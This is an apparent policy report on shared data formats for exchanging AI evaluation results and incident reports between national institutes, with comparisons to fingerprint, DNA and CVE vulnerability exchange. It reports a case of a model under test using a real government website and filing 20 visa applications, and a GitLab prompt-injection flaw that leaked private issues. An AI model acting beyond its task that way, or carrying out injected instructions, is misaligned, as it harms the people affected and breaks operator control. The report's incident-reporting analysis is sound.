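# Shared data formats for exchanging AI evaluation results and incident reports between national institutes

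## Who exchanges findings about AI, and how meaning gets lost

Around a dozen governments now have a body that tests advanced AI models or handles reports about their failures. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a centre at its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This report calls all such bodies "institutes". People in these countries use many of the same models, so one institute's findings about a model are often useful to another. A shared data format is an agreement on which facts go into a record of such findings, what those facts are called, and what words or units are used to express them. AI institutes are only starting to exchange records this way, though police forces and software security teams have done so for decades.

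Suppose one institute gets a single line from another: model X scored 60% on test Y. It looks complete. There is a model, a test and a number. But the people who receive it cannot tell:

- Which model X. One name may cover several dated versions, and the same version can perform differently from one hosting company to the next. The developer's safeguards, which make a model refuse dangerous requests, may have been on or off.
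- Which test Y. Many tests come in several editions, or have parts that differ in difficulty.
- How the testers put the questions: the wording, the amount of randomness in the model's answers, how long it could reason, how many attempts it had.
- Whether 60% is good. On a maths test, higher is better. On a test made of dangerous requests, 60% could be the share the model refused or the share it carried out.
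- How firm the number is. If the test has 50 questions, the usual 95% margin runs from about 46% to 74%. With 5,000 questions it runs from about 59% to 61%.
- Who ran the test, and why. A developer has different incentives from an outsider, and a tester who wants the model's best possible performance will get a different number from one who wants to know what ordinary users see.

The gaps can matter a lot. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's model LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The testers had used different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and scores its answers. Anyone who saw only one score would not have known from it that the other was possible.

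*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, so there was usually no second score to compare. These results came from leaderboards, papers and company pages. The institutes' own files may well be in better order, but outsiders have little means of checking.

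### The institutes and their Network

The main forum for exchange is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: the United States, Canada, the UK, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, NIST (2026) credits its own centre with founding the Network. The members changed the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator, as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

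The American centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in February 2026, had also changed its name by October, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with two US security agencies, uses "SI" where other governments write "AI". A foreign institute that searched the documents it receives from the US for "AI incident" could easily find nothing.

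Members mostly exchange prose, at least in public. They meet alongside the big AI research conferences. In February 2026 they published a list of points of agreement, and in July, around a meeting in Seoul, they published their first best-practice document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they also showed one another software tools in Seoul, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote an essay on an open question. Members have also run joint tests and written reports on them.

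The best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), comes closest to a common record. It advises testers to record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code, the settings and the state of the safeguards, and to keep full logs of inputs and outputs. These records would answer most of the questions about model X. But the document doesn't specify what to call these facts, how to express them or what type of file to store them in. One institute could write "reasoning effort: high" and another a maximum number of words of reasoning, and both would have followed the advice. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, or how to test safeguards or AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work through many steps by themselves.

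### Does an official format exist?

The Network has not adopted a common file format for evaluation results or any other record, nor has it settled on a common report. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that participants at San Diego could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and that what information to share remained an open question. The nearest thing to a shared file is probably the log produced by Inspect, the UK institute's free harness, but the Network's guidance recommends Singapore's Moonshot as well as Inspect. *Every Eval Ever* is a format designed for results, with software that converts logs from Inspect and two other harnesses into it. Researchers at universities and companies run it, and no government has made it official.

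An official shared format for incident reports exists, but no institute appears to use it yet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, listed 29 criteria for describing an AI incident in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). ETSI, a European standards body, turned these into a machine-readable format in March 2026 because, according to its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), existing collections of AI incidents have different record structures and are not interoperable. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have had a separate project, *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, since July 2025, but it is unfinished. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as an area for future work.

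Ten institutes can arguably manage without a shared format while reports are few and the people who wrote them are still in the job. A well-written report has room for caveats that no set of fields will hold, and staff can call each other if something is unclear. Reports and phone calls work much less well for comparing three years of results across many models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that preparing for a large study of evaluation results takes weeks of data cleaning, when such a study is possible at all.

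### What a format consists of

Formats of this kind usually come as JSON, a plain-text notation that people and programs can both read. Each field has a name and a value. Curly brackets group fields that belong together, and square brackets hold a list. The line about model X might become the following, with invented values and field names mostly from Batzner and colleagues:

```json
{
  "source_metadata": { "evaluator_relationship": "third_party" },
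  "model_info": {
    "name": "developer-a/model-x",
    "inference_platform": "unknown"
  },
  "generation_config": { "temperature": 0 },
  "evaluation_results": [
    { "test": "test-y", "lower_is_better": false, "score": 0.60 }
  ]
}
```

The reader now knows that an outside party ran the test with the randomness setting ("temperature") at zero, and that higher scores are better. The sender also says they did not know which company served the model, which is much better than saying nothing about it.

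A schema formally describes such a record by specifying its fields, the values each may take, and which fields the sender must fill in. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026), the schema for incident reports, requires eight fields, including a title, a description and a severity. The date of the incident, the country where it happened and the name of the AI system are optional, so a report can omit all three and still follow the schema.

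A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of permitted values, each with a written definition. The value "third_party" in the JSON above comes from such a list in *Every Eval Ever*, which uses "first_party" for a model's developer, "third_party" for an independent tester, and "self" for whoever contributed the record. Without the definitions, two institutes can pick the same word and mean different things.

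When two vocabularies already exist, someone has to write a crosswalk, a table that maps the terms or fields of one to those of the other. For NIST, NSA and CISA, an "SI control incident" is an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. Harm is not part of the definition. ETSI, after the OECD, reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could. A crosswalk might start like this:

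| US document | ETSI, after the OECD |
|---|---|
| SI control incident, and harm followed | incident |
| SI control incident, and harm could plausibly have followed | hazard |
| SI control incident, with no plausible harm | no counterpart |
| no counterpart | incident in which a person told the system to do harm |

The receiving institute can use the crosswalk only if it knows whether harm followed. If the American record has no field for that, even a carefully made crosswalk is useless.

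Countries will also want fields of their own. A national profile is a country's documented set of additions to a shared schema and restrictions on it. An institute could make ETSI's optional date and country fields compulsory for its own reporters and add a field for a domestic case number, which foreign readers could ignore without losing anything. The OECD framework allows this kind of tailoring, and a project page from BSI, the British standards body, describes a similar aim of making reports comparable across countries while leaving each country free to decide how to implement them. Comparability and national freedom are compatible as long as a profile only adds fields or tightens existing requirements. If a profile gave "serious incident" a new local meaning, that country's reports would no longer be comparable with others, even though the files would look correct.

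### Reading a file and understanding it

Specialists distinguish syntactic interoperability, where the receiver's software can read the file, from semantic interoperability, where the reader draws the conclusion that the sender's evidence supports, no stronger and no weaker.

ETSI's incident schema, as printed, has errors in both syntax and meaning. Several of its lists lack commas, and some fields have "{true, false}" where JSON requires the name of a data type, so a program that tries to load the schema will stop with an error. An engineer could fix these mistakes in an afternoon. The more serious problem is that the standard defines "incident material", one of the eight required fields, in two different ways. The body of the standard defines it as the web address of supporting documents, but the annex with the JSON describes it as the organisation that developed or deployed the system.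 One sender will enter a link and another a company's name. Both entries are text, so both will pass a conformance test, the automatic check that a record obeys its schema.

Test results are also misread without anyone noticing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. To compute it, a tester divides the model's total prediction error over a text by the text's length and takes the exponential. Some programs count length in words and others in tokens, which are the word fragments that models work with. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error gives Llama-2-7B, another Meta model, a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. An institute that received these figures from two countries, both labelled "perplexity", would wrongly conclude that they came from two models, one far worse than the other.

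The test of any schema is what a receiving institute can and cannot conclude from a record. The institute must first be able to read the file, but a schema can't supply facts that nobody wrote down. Batzner and colleagues concede that when details of how a company served a model are missing, their format can expose a discrepancy without always explaining it.

### Three records that refer to one another

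Institutes need to exchange three kinds of record. A model identifier specifies the model and version that a finding is about. An evaluation result contains what a test found and how the testers arrived at it. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system led to harm, or a near miss in which it could have.

One event may need all three. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that a model had strayed from its task during testing. As Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them.

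Picture an institute in another country whose ministries use a model from the same company. Its first worry will be whether theirs is the same model, and only a precise identifier can settle that. It will also want to know what tools and internet access the model had during the test, which belongs in the evaluation record. The link should run the other way as well, because anyone who relies on scores from those test runs ought to learn that the model wandered out of the test while earning them. In JSON the connection takes very little:

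```json
{
  "incident": "incident-17",
  "model": "model-x-version-3",
  "during_evaluation": "run-204"
}
```

The incident report holds only the labels of the other two records, so their details stay in one place. If the testers later correct run 204, everyone who follows its label finds the correction. ETSI's schema has no field for a test run, and its field for the system's name and version is optional free text, so a sender could write just "Claude" and still conform.

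The model identifier is the most important of the three because the other two records depend on it. If two institutes use "model-x-version-3" for different models, an analyst will match a test result from one country with an incident that involved another model, and may never notice the error.

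## How police forces exchange fingerprints and DNA profiles

Police forces have a similar problem identifying people. A man arrested in one country may give a false name but have a file under his real name in another, and only his fingerprints or DNA connect the two. If the two forces record these differently, their computers can miss a match or report a false one. Police forces have worked on common formats for forty years and have made many mistakes that AI institutes could still avoid.

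Police forces exchange fingerprints in the ANSI/NIST-ITL format, named after the American National Standards Institute and the laboratory at NIST that maintains it. The first version came out in 1986, and NIST counts six revisions since. The latest, the 2025 edition, won unanimous approval in a ballot in January 2026. It runs to 621 pages, according to Biometric Update's *NIST updates biometric data exchange format standard*, and covers faces, irises, palms, tattoos and DNA as well as fingers. NIST's publication record lists the new edition, *Information Technology* by Stathakis, Fiumara and colleagues (2026), as Special Publication 500-290e4, but NIST's page about the standard gives the number as 500-294.

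### Numbered records in one file

A file in this format consists of records, and each kind of record has a number. The 2015 edition, NIST (2015), has about twenty kinds, including these:

| Type | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Facts about the file: sender, recipient, date, purpose, list of the other records |
| 2 | Descriptive text, in fields that the users define |
| 9 | Minutiae, the points where a fingerprint's ridges end or split |
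| 10 | Photographs of faces, scars and tattoos |
| 14 | Fingerprint images |
| 18 | DNA |
| 98 | Security data, such as a digital signature |

Every file has exactly one Type-1 record, which comes first, and at least one record of another type. The Type-1 record is still compulsory, and still first, in the 2025 edition. A much shortened file might look like this, with invented values on the left and explanations on the right:

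```
1.002:0502         edition of the standard (the 2015 one)
1.005:20261205     date
1.008:AGENCY-A     agency that sent the file
1.013:DOMAIN-X     whose definitions the Type-2 fields follow
2.050:DOE          a field that Domain X has defined
14.013:2           which finger (2 is the right index finger)
14.999:(image)     the picture itself
```

The number before the dot is the record type and the number after it is the field.

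Field 1.002 identifies the edition of the standard that the receiving software should apply. The value is 0500 for the 2011 edition, 0501 for the 2013 update and 0502 for the 2015 update. Even small differences between editions can matter. In the 2007 edition, the codes for finger positions in one record type ran from 0 to 14, and the 2011 edition added a code 15. An old program that reads a 15 can at least use the version field to determine that the file uses a newer edition than the program supports, and is not corrupt.

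Field 1.013 names a domain, which is a group of agencies that have agreed on the meaning of the Type-2 fields. The standard itself doesn't define these fields from 2.003 upwards, so field 2.050 is a surname in Domain X but could be an eye colour in another domain. Each domain has a registrar, who keeps a list with one definition per field number. If the sender leaves out the domain, the default in the 2015 edition is NORAM, the North American domain. If a European sender forgot the field, American software would therefore read the file with the wrong definitions, and the file wouldn't look incomplete. A format for AI records would be better without a default domain.

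The standard also sets minimum quality. A fingerprint image needs at least 500 pixels per inch, and an image of a print from a crime scene needs 1,000. Each photograph of a face carries a level, ranging from 1 for a surveillance image to 51 for best practice. A basic mugshot is level 30, and 0 means "unknown". The receiving agency decides which levels to accept, so it can reject every photograph below 30 without opening it.

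Agencies can write all of this in two ways. The traditional encoding uses field numbers, as in the example, with invisible characters to separate one field from the next. The XML encoding, which dates from 2008, uses names in angle brackets. A chart from a 2007 NIST workshop on the XML version would turn the line `1.002:0502` into this:

```xml
<ITLVersionNumber>
  <ITLMajorVersionNumber>05</ITLMajorVersionNumber>
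  <ITLMinorVersionNumber>02</ITLMinorVersionNumber>
</ITLVersionNumber>
```

Since 2011, the main text of the standard has covered only the content, with the rules for each encoding in annexes. This separation let voters approve the 2025 edition in January 2026, before its XML and JSON encodings were finished. A working group was still drafting them in July. AI institutes could likewise agree on what information to exchange before they settle how to encode it.

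The two encodings aren't perfectly equivalent. A local time in XML may include its time zone, but the traditional encoding has no room for one, so anyone converting a file from XML has to drop it. NIST and the voters have set the traditional encoding's end date at 31 December 2035, almost fifty years after the first version. A format that institutes choose in a hurry for AI records is likely to stay in use for a long time too.

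### How the FBI and Interpol extend the core

Most agencies use a national profile of the standard, which NIST calls an application profile, rather than the standard alone. Such a profile also defines the organisation's Type-2 fields. The FBI's profile, the Electronic Biometric Transmission Specification (EBTS), serves criminal justice agencies across the United States, according to NIEM's *Electronic Biometric Transmission Specification (EBTS) v11.0*.

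Interpol, through which police forces in most countries cooperate, has its own profile, INT-I. The October 2005 version (INTERPOL, 2005) extends the 2000 edition of the standard. Its Type-1 record uses the same field numbers as the American one: 1.005 for the date, 1.007 for the destination, 1.008 for the sender and 1.013 for the domain. A third country's system that supports only the core can therefore open a file from either organisation and read the sender, the date and the fingerprint images. The only part it cannot process is the Type-2 text.

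A reader of such a file needs two version numbers, one for the core and one for the profile. The profile's name doesn't fully identify it, because the US Department of Defense also has a profile called EBTS, and the initials stand for the same words. Field 1.016 therefore records the organisation responsible for the profile along with its name and version. The sender can list several profiles in this field, but the Type-2 record must then satisfy all of them, which is possible only if their definitions don't conflict.

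NIST supplies software that checks files for conformance using machine-readable tables of field and transaction definitions. The 2015 edition divides both conformance and interoperability into syntactic and semantic kinds. Software can confirm that "2" is a permitted finger code, but it can't easily confirm that the print came from the right index finger and not the left.

Some of the remaining problems arise because agencies can define the same term differently. In the ballot on the 2025 edition, the US Department of Homeland Security pointed out that the standard has no explicit "sex" field for Type-2 records. One agency could take "sex" to mean the sex an authority has on file, another the result of a genetic test, and a third the person's gender identity. NIST replied that it was too late in the process to make the change and deferred the question to an addendum.

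In the same ballot, the Swiss federal police made a smaller complaint about a list of colour spaces, which are ways of representing colour in an image. The list described the code "UNK" as "undefined", and the Swiss thought the description should be "unknown". NIST agreed that the code was unfortunate. But the description was correct, because an undefined colour space is different from an unknown one, and agencies had used the code in this sense since 2007. Changing the code could disrupt many systems, so it stayed, although a better one would have been easy to choose in 2007.

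### When every vendor reads the same finger differently

Fingerprint images are bulky, so many systems instead exchange templates, which list a print's minutiae with the position and direction of each. One company's software may have to compare templates made by another's. NIST tested how well this works in the MINEX04 study, where the fifteen companies that signed up had to use a common template format called INCITS 378.

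The study needed three pieces of software for each comparison. Program X made a template when a person first enrolled, program Y made another when the person came back, and program Z compared the two. The main measure was the false non-match rate, the share of genuine pairs that Z failed to recognise. Slides by NIST define the cost of mixing vendors as an "excess" error:

excess = (error of Z on templates from X and Y) − (error of Z on its own templates)

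If a matcher misses 0.5% of genuine pairs with its own templates and 1.5% with its competitors' templates, the excess is one percentage point.

Grother, McCabe and colleagues (2006) found in *MINEX Performance and Interoperability of the INCITS 378 Fingerprint Template* that the best matcher missed fewer than 1% of genuine pairs on templates from 13 of the 14 vendors. That figure is for two index fingers per person and settings that let through one impostor in a hundred. They also found that making good templates was generally easier for companies than comparing them.

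The other results depend on the fingerprints and products tested. NIST's summary slides list the groups of products that worked together with an average error just under 1%. On one of the better sets of fingerprints, the group had 11 products on each side of the exchange. On one of the poorer sets, it had only 4 on one side and 5 on the other, and these fell to 3 and 2 if even the worst pairing had to stay under 1%. So a claim that two products are "interoperable" means little without a required accuracy and a description of the data.

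Accuracy fell even though all the programs used the same format and put the coordinates in the correct fields. Part of the reason is that the programs differed in where they placed minutiae, such as the point where a ridge ends. NIST looked at the positions each program had recorded over many prints and found regular patterns that real fingers would not produce, a sign that the software was putting points in slightly wrong places. Two statistical models that used such patterns accounted for about 49% and 60% of the variation in excess error.

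The companies also made an enhanced template with more information about the ridges. It performed "only marginally better" than the basic one, according to NIST's report, as quoted in Washington Technology's *NIST* (2006).

NIST later made the test permanent. A company that wants to sell a matcher for US government identity cards submits it to NIST, which runs it on templates from other companies' software and checks whether it still matches fingerprints correctly. A conformance test would only check whether the templates follow the format. NIST's *4H Ongoing MINEX* (2015) reports the results for one such matcher.

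MINEX04 dealt with checking a person against one record, as a fingerprint door lock does. A false match rate of one in a hundred can be tolerable for that purpose, but it is far too high for a search, because comparing one finger with a database of a million would produce about 10,000 false matches. The problem is larger for DNA databases, since entire countries compare their files with each other.

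### DNA profiles as pairs of numbers

Human DNA has places where a short sequence repeats several times in a row. Geneticists call the sequence a short tandem repeat and the place a locus (plural loci). The number of repeats varies a lot from person to person. Everyone has two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so a laboratory reports two numbers for each one, such as 15 and 17. A value like 9.3 means nine full repeats and three letters of another. A profile is a short list of these pairs.

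Two DNA profiles can be compared only at loci that both laboratories measured, so countries have agreed on standard sets. The European Standard Set began with seven loci and later gained five more. The United States began with a core of 13 and moved to 20 in January 2017. The original American core included all seven of the original European loci, and the current one includes all twelve, so the overlap between full American and European profiles has grown from seven loci to twelve without either side having to adopt the other's list.

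Here is how a profile from a crime scene and one from a suspect might compare at the seven original loci, again with invented values:

| Locus | Crime scene | Suspect |
|---|---|---|
| D3S1358 | 15, 17 | 15, 17 |
| vWA | 16, 18 | 16, 18 |
| D8S1179 | 13, 13 | 13, 13 |
| D21S11 | 28, 30 | 28, 30 |
| D18S51 | 12, 16 | 12, 16 |
| TH01 | 6, 9.3 | 6, 9.3 |
| FGA | 22, 24 | 24, 26 |

Six loci match fully, and the seventh differs in one of its two numbers. The profiles might come from the same person, with a laboratory error causing the difference, or from different people.

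### Searching without names

Interpol has kept a central database of DNA profiles since 2002, which police reach through its DNA Gateway. The database now has more than 280,000 profiles from 87 countries, according to Interpol. Each profile arrives as a string of letters and numbers with no name attached. The country that sent a profile still owns it and can choose which other countries may compare their own profiles with it.

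The EU's Prüm system has no central database. Seven countries signed the Treaty of Prüm in 2005, and two decisions of the EU's Council turned it into EU law in 2008. The custodian of the Dutch DNA database, van der Beek (2011), in *Forensic DNA Profiles Crossing Borders in Europe*, describes how a search works:

1. Each country copies the profiles that meet the common rules from its national database into a separate one for Prüm.
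2. A country that wants a search encrypts the profile and e-mails it to one or more of the others over a secure government network.
3. Software in the receiving country compares it with the Prüm database there and sends back the result. Staff in both countries can see it.
4. If there is a match, the countries exchange names and case details through the ordinary channels of legal assistance.

Practitioners call this a hit/no-hit query. The first three steps are automatic and do not reveal anyone's identity. A country can therefore open its entire database to foreign searches and still decide case by case, under its own law, whether to release a name.

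EU Regulation 2024/982 replaces the many separate connections between countries with a central router and adds facial images and police records to the system. The country that holds a file still reveals the person's identity only after a confirmed match. It must then send a basic set of personal data within 48 hours, subject to its own rules on judicial approval.

Automatic comparison needs strict rules about which profiles can be included. Under the 2008 system, a known person's profile had to include at least six of the seven original European loci, and a crime-scene profile needed at least six from the European set. The system excluded mixtures of several people's DNA and crime-scene profiles already linked to a person. Countries could also withhold some profiles, such as those of laboratory staff, which they keep to detect contamination.

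Other rules decided what counted as a match. Two profiles had to agree fully at six loci or more, and the software tolerated one further deviation. It sorted the results by quality:

- Quality 1: every number at every shared locus is identical.
- Quality 2: one profile has a wildcard, a symbol for a number that the laboratory couldn't determine.
- Quality 3: one number differs by a single letter of DNA, such as 9.2 and 9.3.
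- Quality 4: one number differs by more, such as 22 and 26.

The profiles in the table above would be a quality 4 match. The software allowed one deviation because laboratories sometimes make mistakes. For example, a technician may mistype a number, or a chemical kit may fail to detect one. When the software found a near match, both countries were supposed to check their original measurements for an error.

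### How many matches are coincidences

Suppose one country has N profiles and another has M, and they compare all of them. There are N × M pairs. If p is the probability that two unrelated people's profiles match by chance, then

expected chance matches = N × M × p

When two countries compare databases of one million profiles each, there are a trillion pairs. If the probability p that a pair matches by chance is one in a billion, the countries should expect 1,000 chance matches. If p is one in ten trillion, they should expect 0.1, which means a roughly 10% risk of at least one.

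What moves p is mostly the number of loci. Say that two unrelated people have the same pair of numbers at a given locus one time in 20, and that the loci are independent of one another. This is only a rough figure, and relatives match much more often, but it shows the scale:

| Loci that match | Probability for one pair of people | Expected chance matches, one million × one million |
|---|---|---|
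| 6 | 1 in 64 million | about 15,600 |
| 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | about 780 |
| 8 | 1 in 26 billion | about 39 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | about 0.1 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,100 trillion | about 0.0002 |

Six loci were plenty when a laboratory compared one suspect with one crime scene, but they are far too few for comparing two national databases. Even when every record is correct, the number of comparisons makes chance matches likely.

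By 1 July 2011, the Netherlands had found 10,138 DNA matches with other countries. More than a third of them (3,676) consisted of six matching loci and one mismatch. Van der Beek attributes this large number to chance. The German database held over 600,000 profiles of people, which covered the seven original loci and one more, called SE33. Dutch profiles normally lacked SE33, so most comparisons between the two countries used only seven loci.

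The tolerance for one mismatch was meant to catch laboratory errors, but it greatly increased the number of false matches, and most near matches were between unrelated people. Under the one-in-20 assumption, if the Dutch send 10,000 crime-scene profiles to a database of 600,000 people, they should expect about 5 full matches by chance at seven shared loci. For a near match, any of the seven loci can be the one that differs. If a third of unrelated pairs have exactly one number in common at a locus, the expected number of near matches is about 220.

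Among the 3,676 near matches at six loci, the Dutch found one real match that a laboratory error would otherwise have hidden. They may have missed others, because they ignored most of these near matches and followed them up only in more serious cases. Near matches at nine or ten loci were rare, and several of them were genuine.

Full matches at six loci were also unreliable. In one case, a Dutch crime-scene profile matched two different people in Germany, and further tests showed that it belonged to neither. The Dutch therefore retested many matches at six and seven loci. They could not raise the minimum number of loci because the rules were fixed until every EU country had joined, and only 11 had at the time.

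When Britain studied whether to join, a UK government feasibility report set out two ways to limit false matches. Britain could withhold its crime-scene profiles with fewer than eight loci, or it could share all of them and follow up mainly those matches with at least eight loci and no mismatch. The second option keeps every profile available for searching, but staff must sort through more false leads.

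The larger standard sets of loci prevent most chance matches between new profiles. At twelve loci, even databases of a million profiles should produce almost no chance matches. But an old profile has only the loci the laboratory measured at the time, so it will keep producing chance matches until someone retests the sample, if the sample still exists.

Interpol has since moved away from counting loci. In April 2026 it announced a method that uses a likelihood ratio (INTERPOL, 2026, *INTERPOL research outlines smarter DNA matching process*). The ratio is the probability of seeing the two profiles if they come from one person, divided by the probability if they come from two unrelated people. Agreement on a rare number counts for more than agreement on a common one, so a partial profile with rare numbers, which the old rule of six would have discarded, can be worth investigating when a longer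 one with common numbers isn't.

### How much of this applies to AI

The layout of the fingerprint standard would suit AI records. Institutes could agree on a small core of fields for the sender, date, model and schema version, and leave the rest to profiles named in each record. The levels for photographs would also work for evaluations. An evaluation record could use a scale with written definitions, including a value for "unknown", to state how well the testers documented their work, and the receiver could set its own minimum.

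Prüm shows why institutes should set that minimum with the future size of the collection in mind. An institute can tolerate gaps when it compares two test results, but if it searches thousands of records for models with similar failures, it will find many coincidental matches. By then, it may need the consent of every other member to tighten the rules.

Institutes could also use hit/no-hit queries. One institute would ask its counterparts whether they have any report about a certain model version, and get a yes or no without seeing the report. This might suit material that an institute can share only under restrictions. But hit/no-hit queries work for DNA because laboratories in Lisbon and Helsinki record the same person's profile in the same way. If two institutes use different names for the same model, the answer will be "no hit", and the institute that asked will wrongly conclude that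 nobody has a report.

A person's DNA profile stays the same for life, and laboratories agree on how to measure it, so two full profiles that differ at several loci almost certainly come from different people. The comparison fails for AI test scores because they depend on the set-up as well as the model, as with LLaMA 65B's two MMLU results, so nobody can assign a sensible value to p for them.

A fingerprint template is a closer match to an evaluation score, because each is one program's interpretation of richer data. Police forces that keep the original image can run better software on it later, and an institute that receives instance-level data can rescore the answers by its own method. But the institute can't change how the testers ran the model. If they allowed one attempt per question, rescoring won't show what the model could have done with five.

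A DNA laboratory that doubts a match can often retest the sample, but an AI institute checking a score from another country has to rerun the test on the same model, which the developer may since have changed or withdrawn.

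## How software vulnerabilities are numbered, described and shared

Software is more like an AI model than a fingerprint is, because its makers keep changing it and other companies build it into their own products. In the 1990s each security company had its own names for the flaws it found, so a customer who used two scanners often couldn't tell whether they had found the same flaw or two different ones.

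The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program began in 1999 to give a single number to each publicly known vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

### From a bug hunter to a screen in Luxembourg

GitLab makes a website where programmers store code and discuss it in threads called issues, some of them private. A researcher who goes by joaxcar found that an attacker could extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI model will read. The news then travelled like this:

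1. Joaxcar reported the flaw to GitLab through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for such reports.
2. GitLab is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign numbers for a defined set of products. It assigned CVE-2024-3303.
3. GitLab repaired the flaw and, in February 2025, published a record in JSON.
4. The record placed the flaw in a class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of mistake. CWE-1427 is the class for prompt injection.
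5. CISA added its own assessment. It knew of no attacks and thought the attack hard to automate, but rated the technical impact "total".
6. The record appeared in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by a computer security centre in Luxembourg. A defender there can read it without contacting GitLab or anyone in the United States.

Much shortened, the record looks like this:

```json
{
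  "cveMetadata": { "cveId": "CVE-2024-3303" },
  "containers": {
    "cna": {
      "affected": [{
        "product": "GitLab",
        "versions": [
          { "version": "16.0", "lessThan": "17.6.5" },
          { "version": "17.7", "lessThan": "17.7.4" },
          { "version": "17.8", "lessThan": "17.8.2" }
        ]
      }]
    },
    "adp": [ { "title": "CISA's additions" } ]
  }
}
```

In a CVE record, the "cna" container holds what the numbering authority wrote, and the "adp" container holds what others added. CISA can therefore add an assessment that differs from GitLab's without overwriting it, and readers can see who made which statement. An AI institute that reruns another's test could attach its own score to the original record in the same way.

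The record needs three version ranges because GitLab maintains several release series at once. Version 17.7.3 has the flaw, but the lower-numbered 17.6.5 doesn't. A single line such as "fixed in 17.8.2" would have misled many customers.

GitLab can't know about every product that contains its software. A company that sells a server with GitLab installed and the AI features removed, for example, can issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives a product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A company that chooses "not affected" should also say why, for example that the vulnerable code is absent. From April to July 2026, the CVE Program tested a way for suppliers to put similar statements directly into CVE records, according to its *CVE Announce* (2026).

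### What counts as one flaw

More than 530 organisations can assign CVE numbers, as Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August. Most do so for flaws in their own products. Organisations called "roots" recruit and supervise them, and authorities of last resort number flaws outside everyone else's scope.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* decide how many numbers to assign. The main test is whether someone could fix one flaw without fixing the other:

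| Situation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Two flaws in one product, each with its own fix | 2 |
| One flaw in a piece of code that a thousand products share | 1 |
| Two companies make the same mistake in their own code | 2 |
| A technical standard that nobody can follow safely | 1 |

Without rules for what counts as a single flaw, a count of software flaws would mostly reflect how each organisation splits them up. Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem.

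Authorities reserve CVE numbers in blocks and hand back those they don't use, so the numbers are not a count of vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-126767 came out on 11 November 2026, and a week later Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's total had passed 100,000.

Spreading the work this widely creates a conflict of interest, because many authorities decide whether their own products have flaws. Flock, which makes surveillance cameras and licence plate readers, gained this right in October 2026, and Kapko (2026) asked in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* whether anyone should trust the company. A researcher who disagrees with an authority can appeal to its root. AI developers could number flaws in their own models far faster than governments could, but outsiders would need a similar right of appeal.

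### Two names for the same product

A defender's scanner has to match the product in a CVE record to the software on its own machines. The older method is Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a naming scheme run by NIST. GitLab's name in it is:

```
cpe:2.3:a:gitlab:gitlab:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
```

The "a" stands for application, the maker and product follow, and each asterisk means "any". Programmers, however, install most open-source software from public registries, which have their own names. A package URL records the registry's name. Log4j, a piece of code that keeps logs inside many thousands of products, had a famous flaw in 2021. Here are its CPE name and its package URL:

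```
cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1:*:*:*:*:*:*:*
pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1
```

No simple rule converts CPE names to package URLs, so somebody has to maintain a mapping between them. A single CPE name can also cover a product made up of several packages, each with its own package URL. Log4j consists of several packages, and only log4j-core had the flaw, so a company that used only log4j-api could get a false alarm from a scanner that relied on the CPE name. But package URLs are of little use for a router or a commercial program that no registry offers.

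Google started another format, OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), for software from registries. An OSV record names the registry and package, gives the versions that introduced and fixed the flaw, and lists the CVE number as an alias. Defenders with both open-source and commercial software usually need both kinds of name. People have started to use package URLs for AI models too.

### Experts score the same flaw differently

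The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, describe the vector, a string that records the judgements. Here is an invented one:

```
CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:L/I:L/A:N
```

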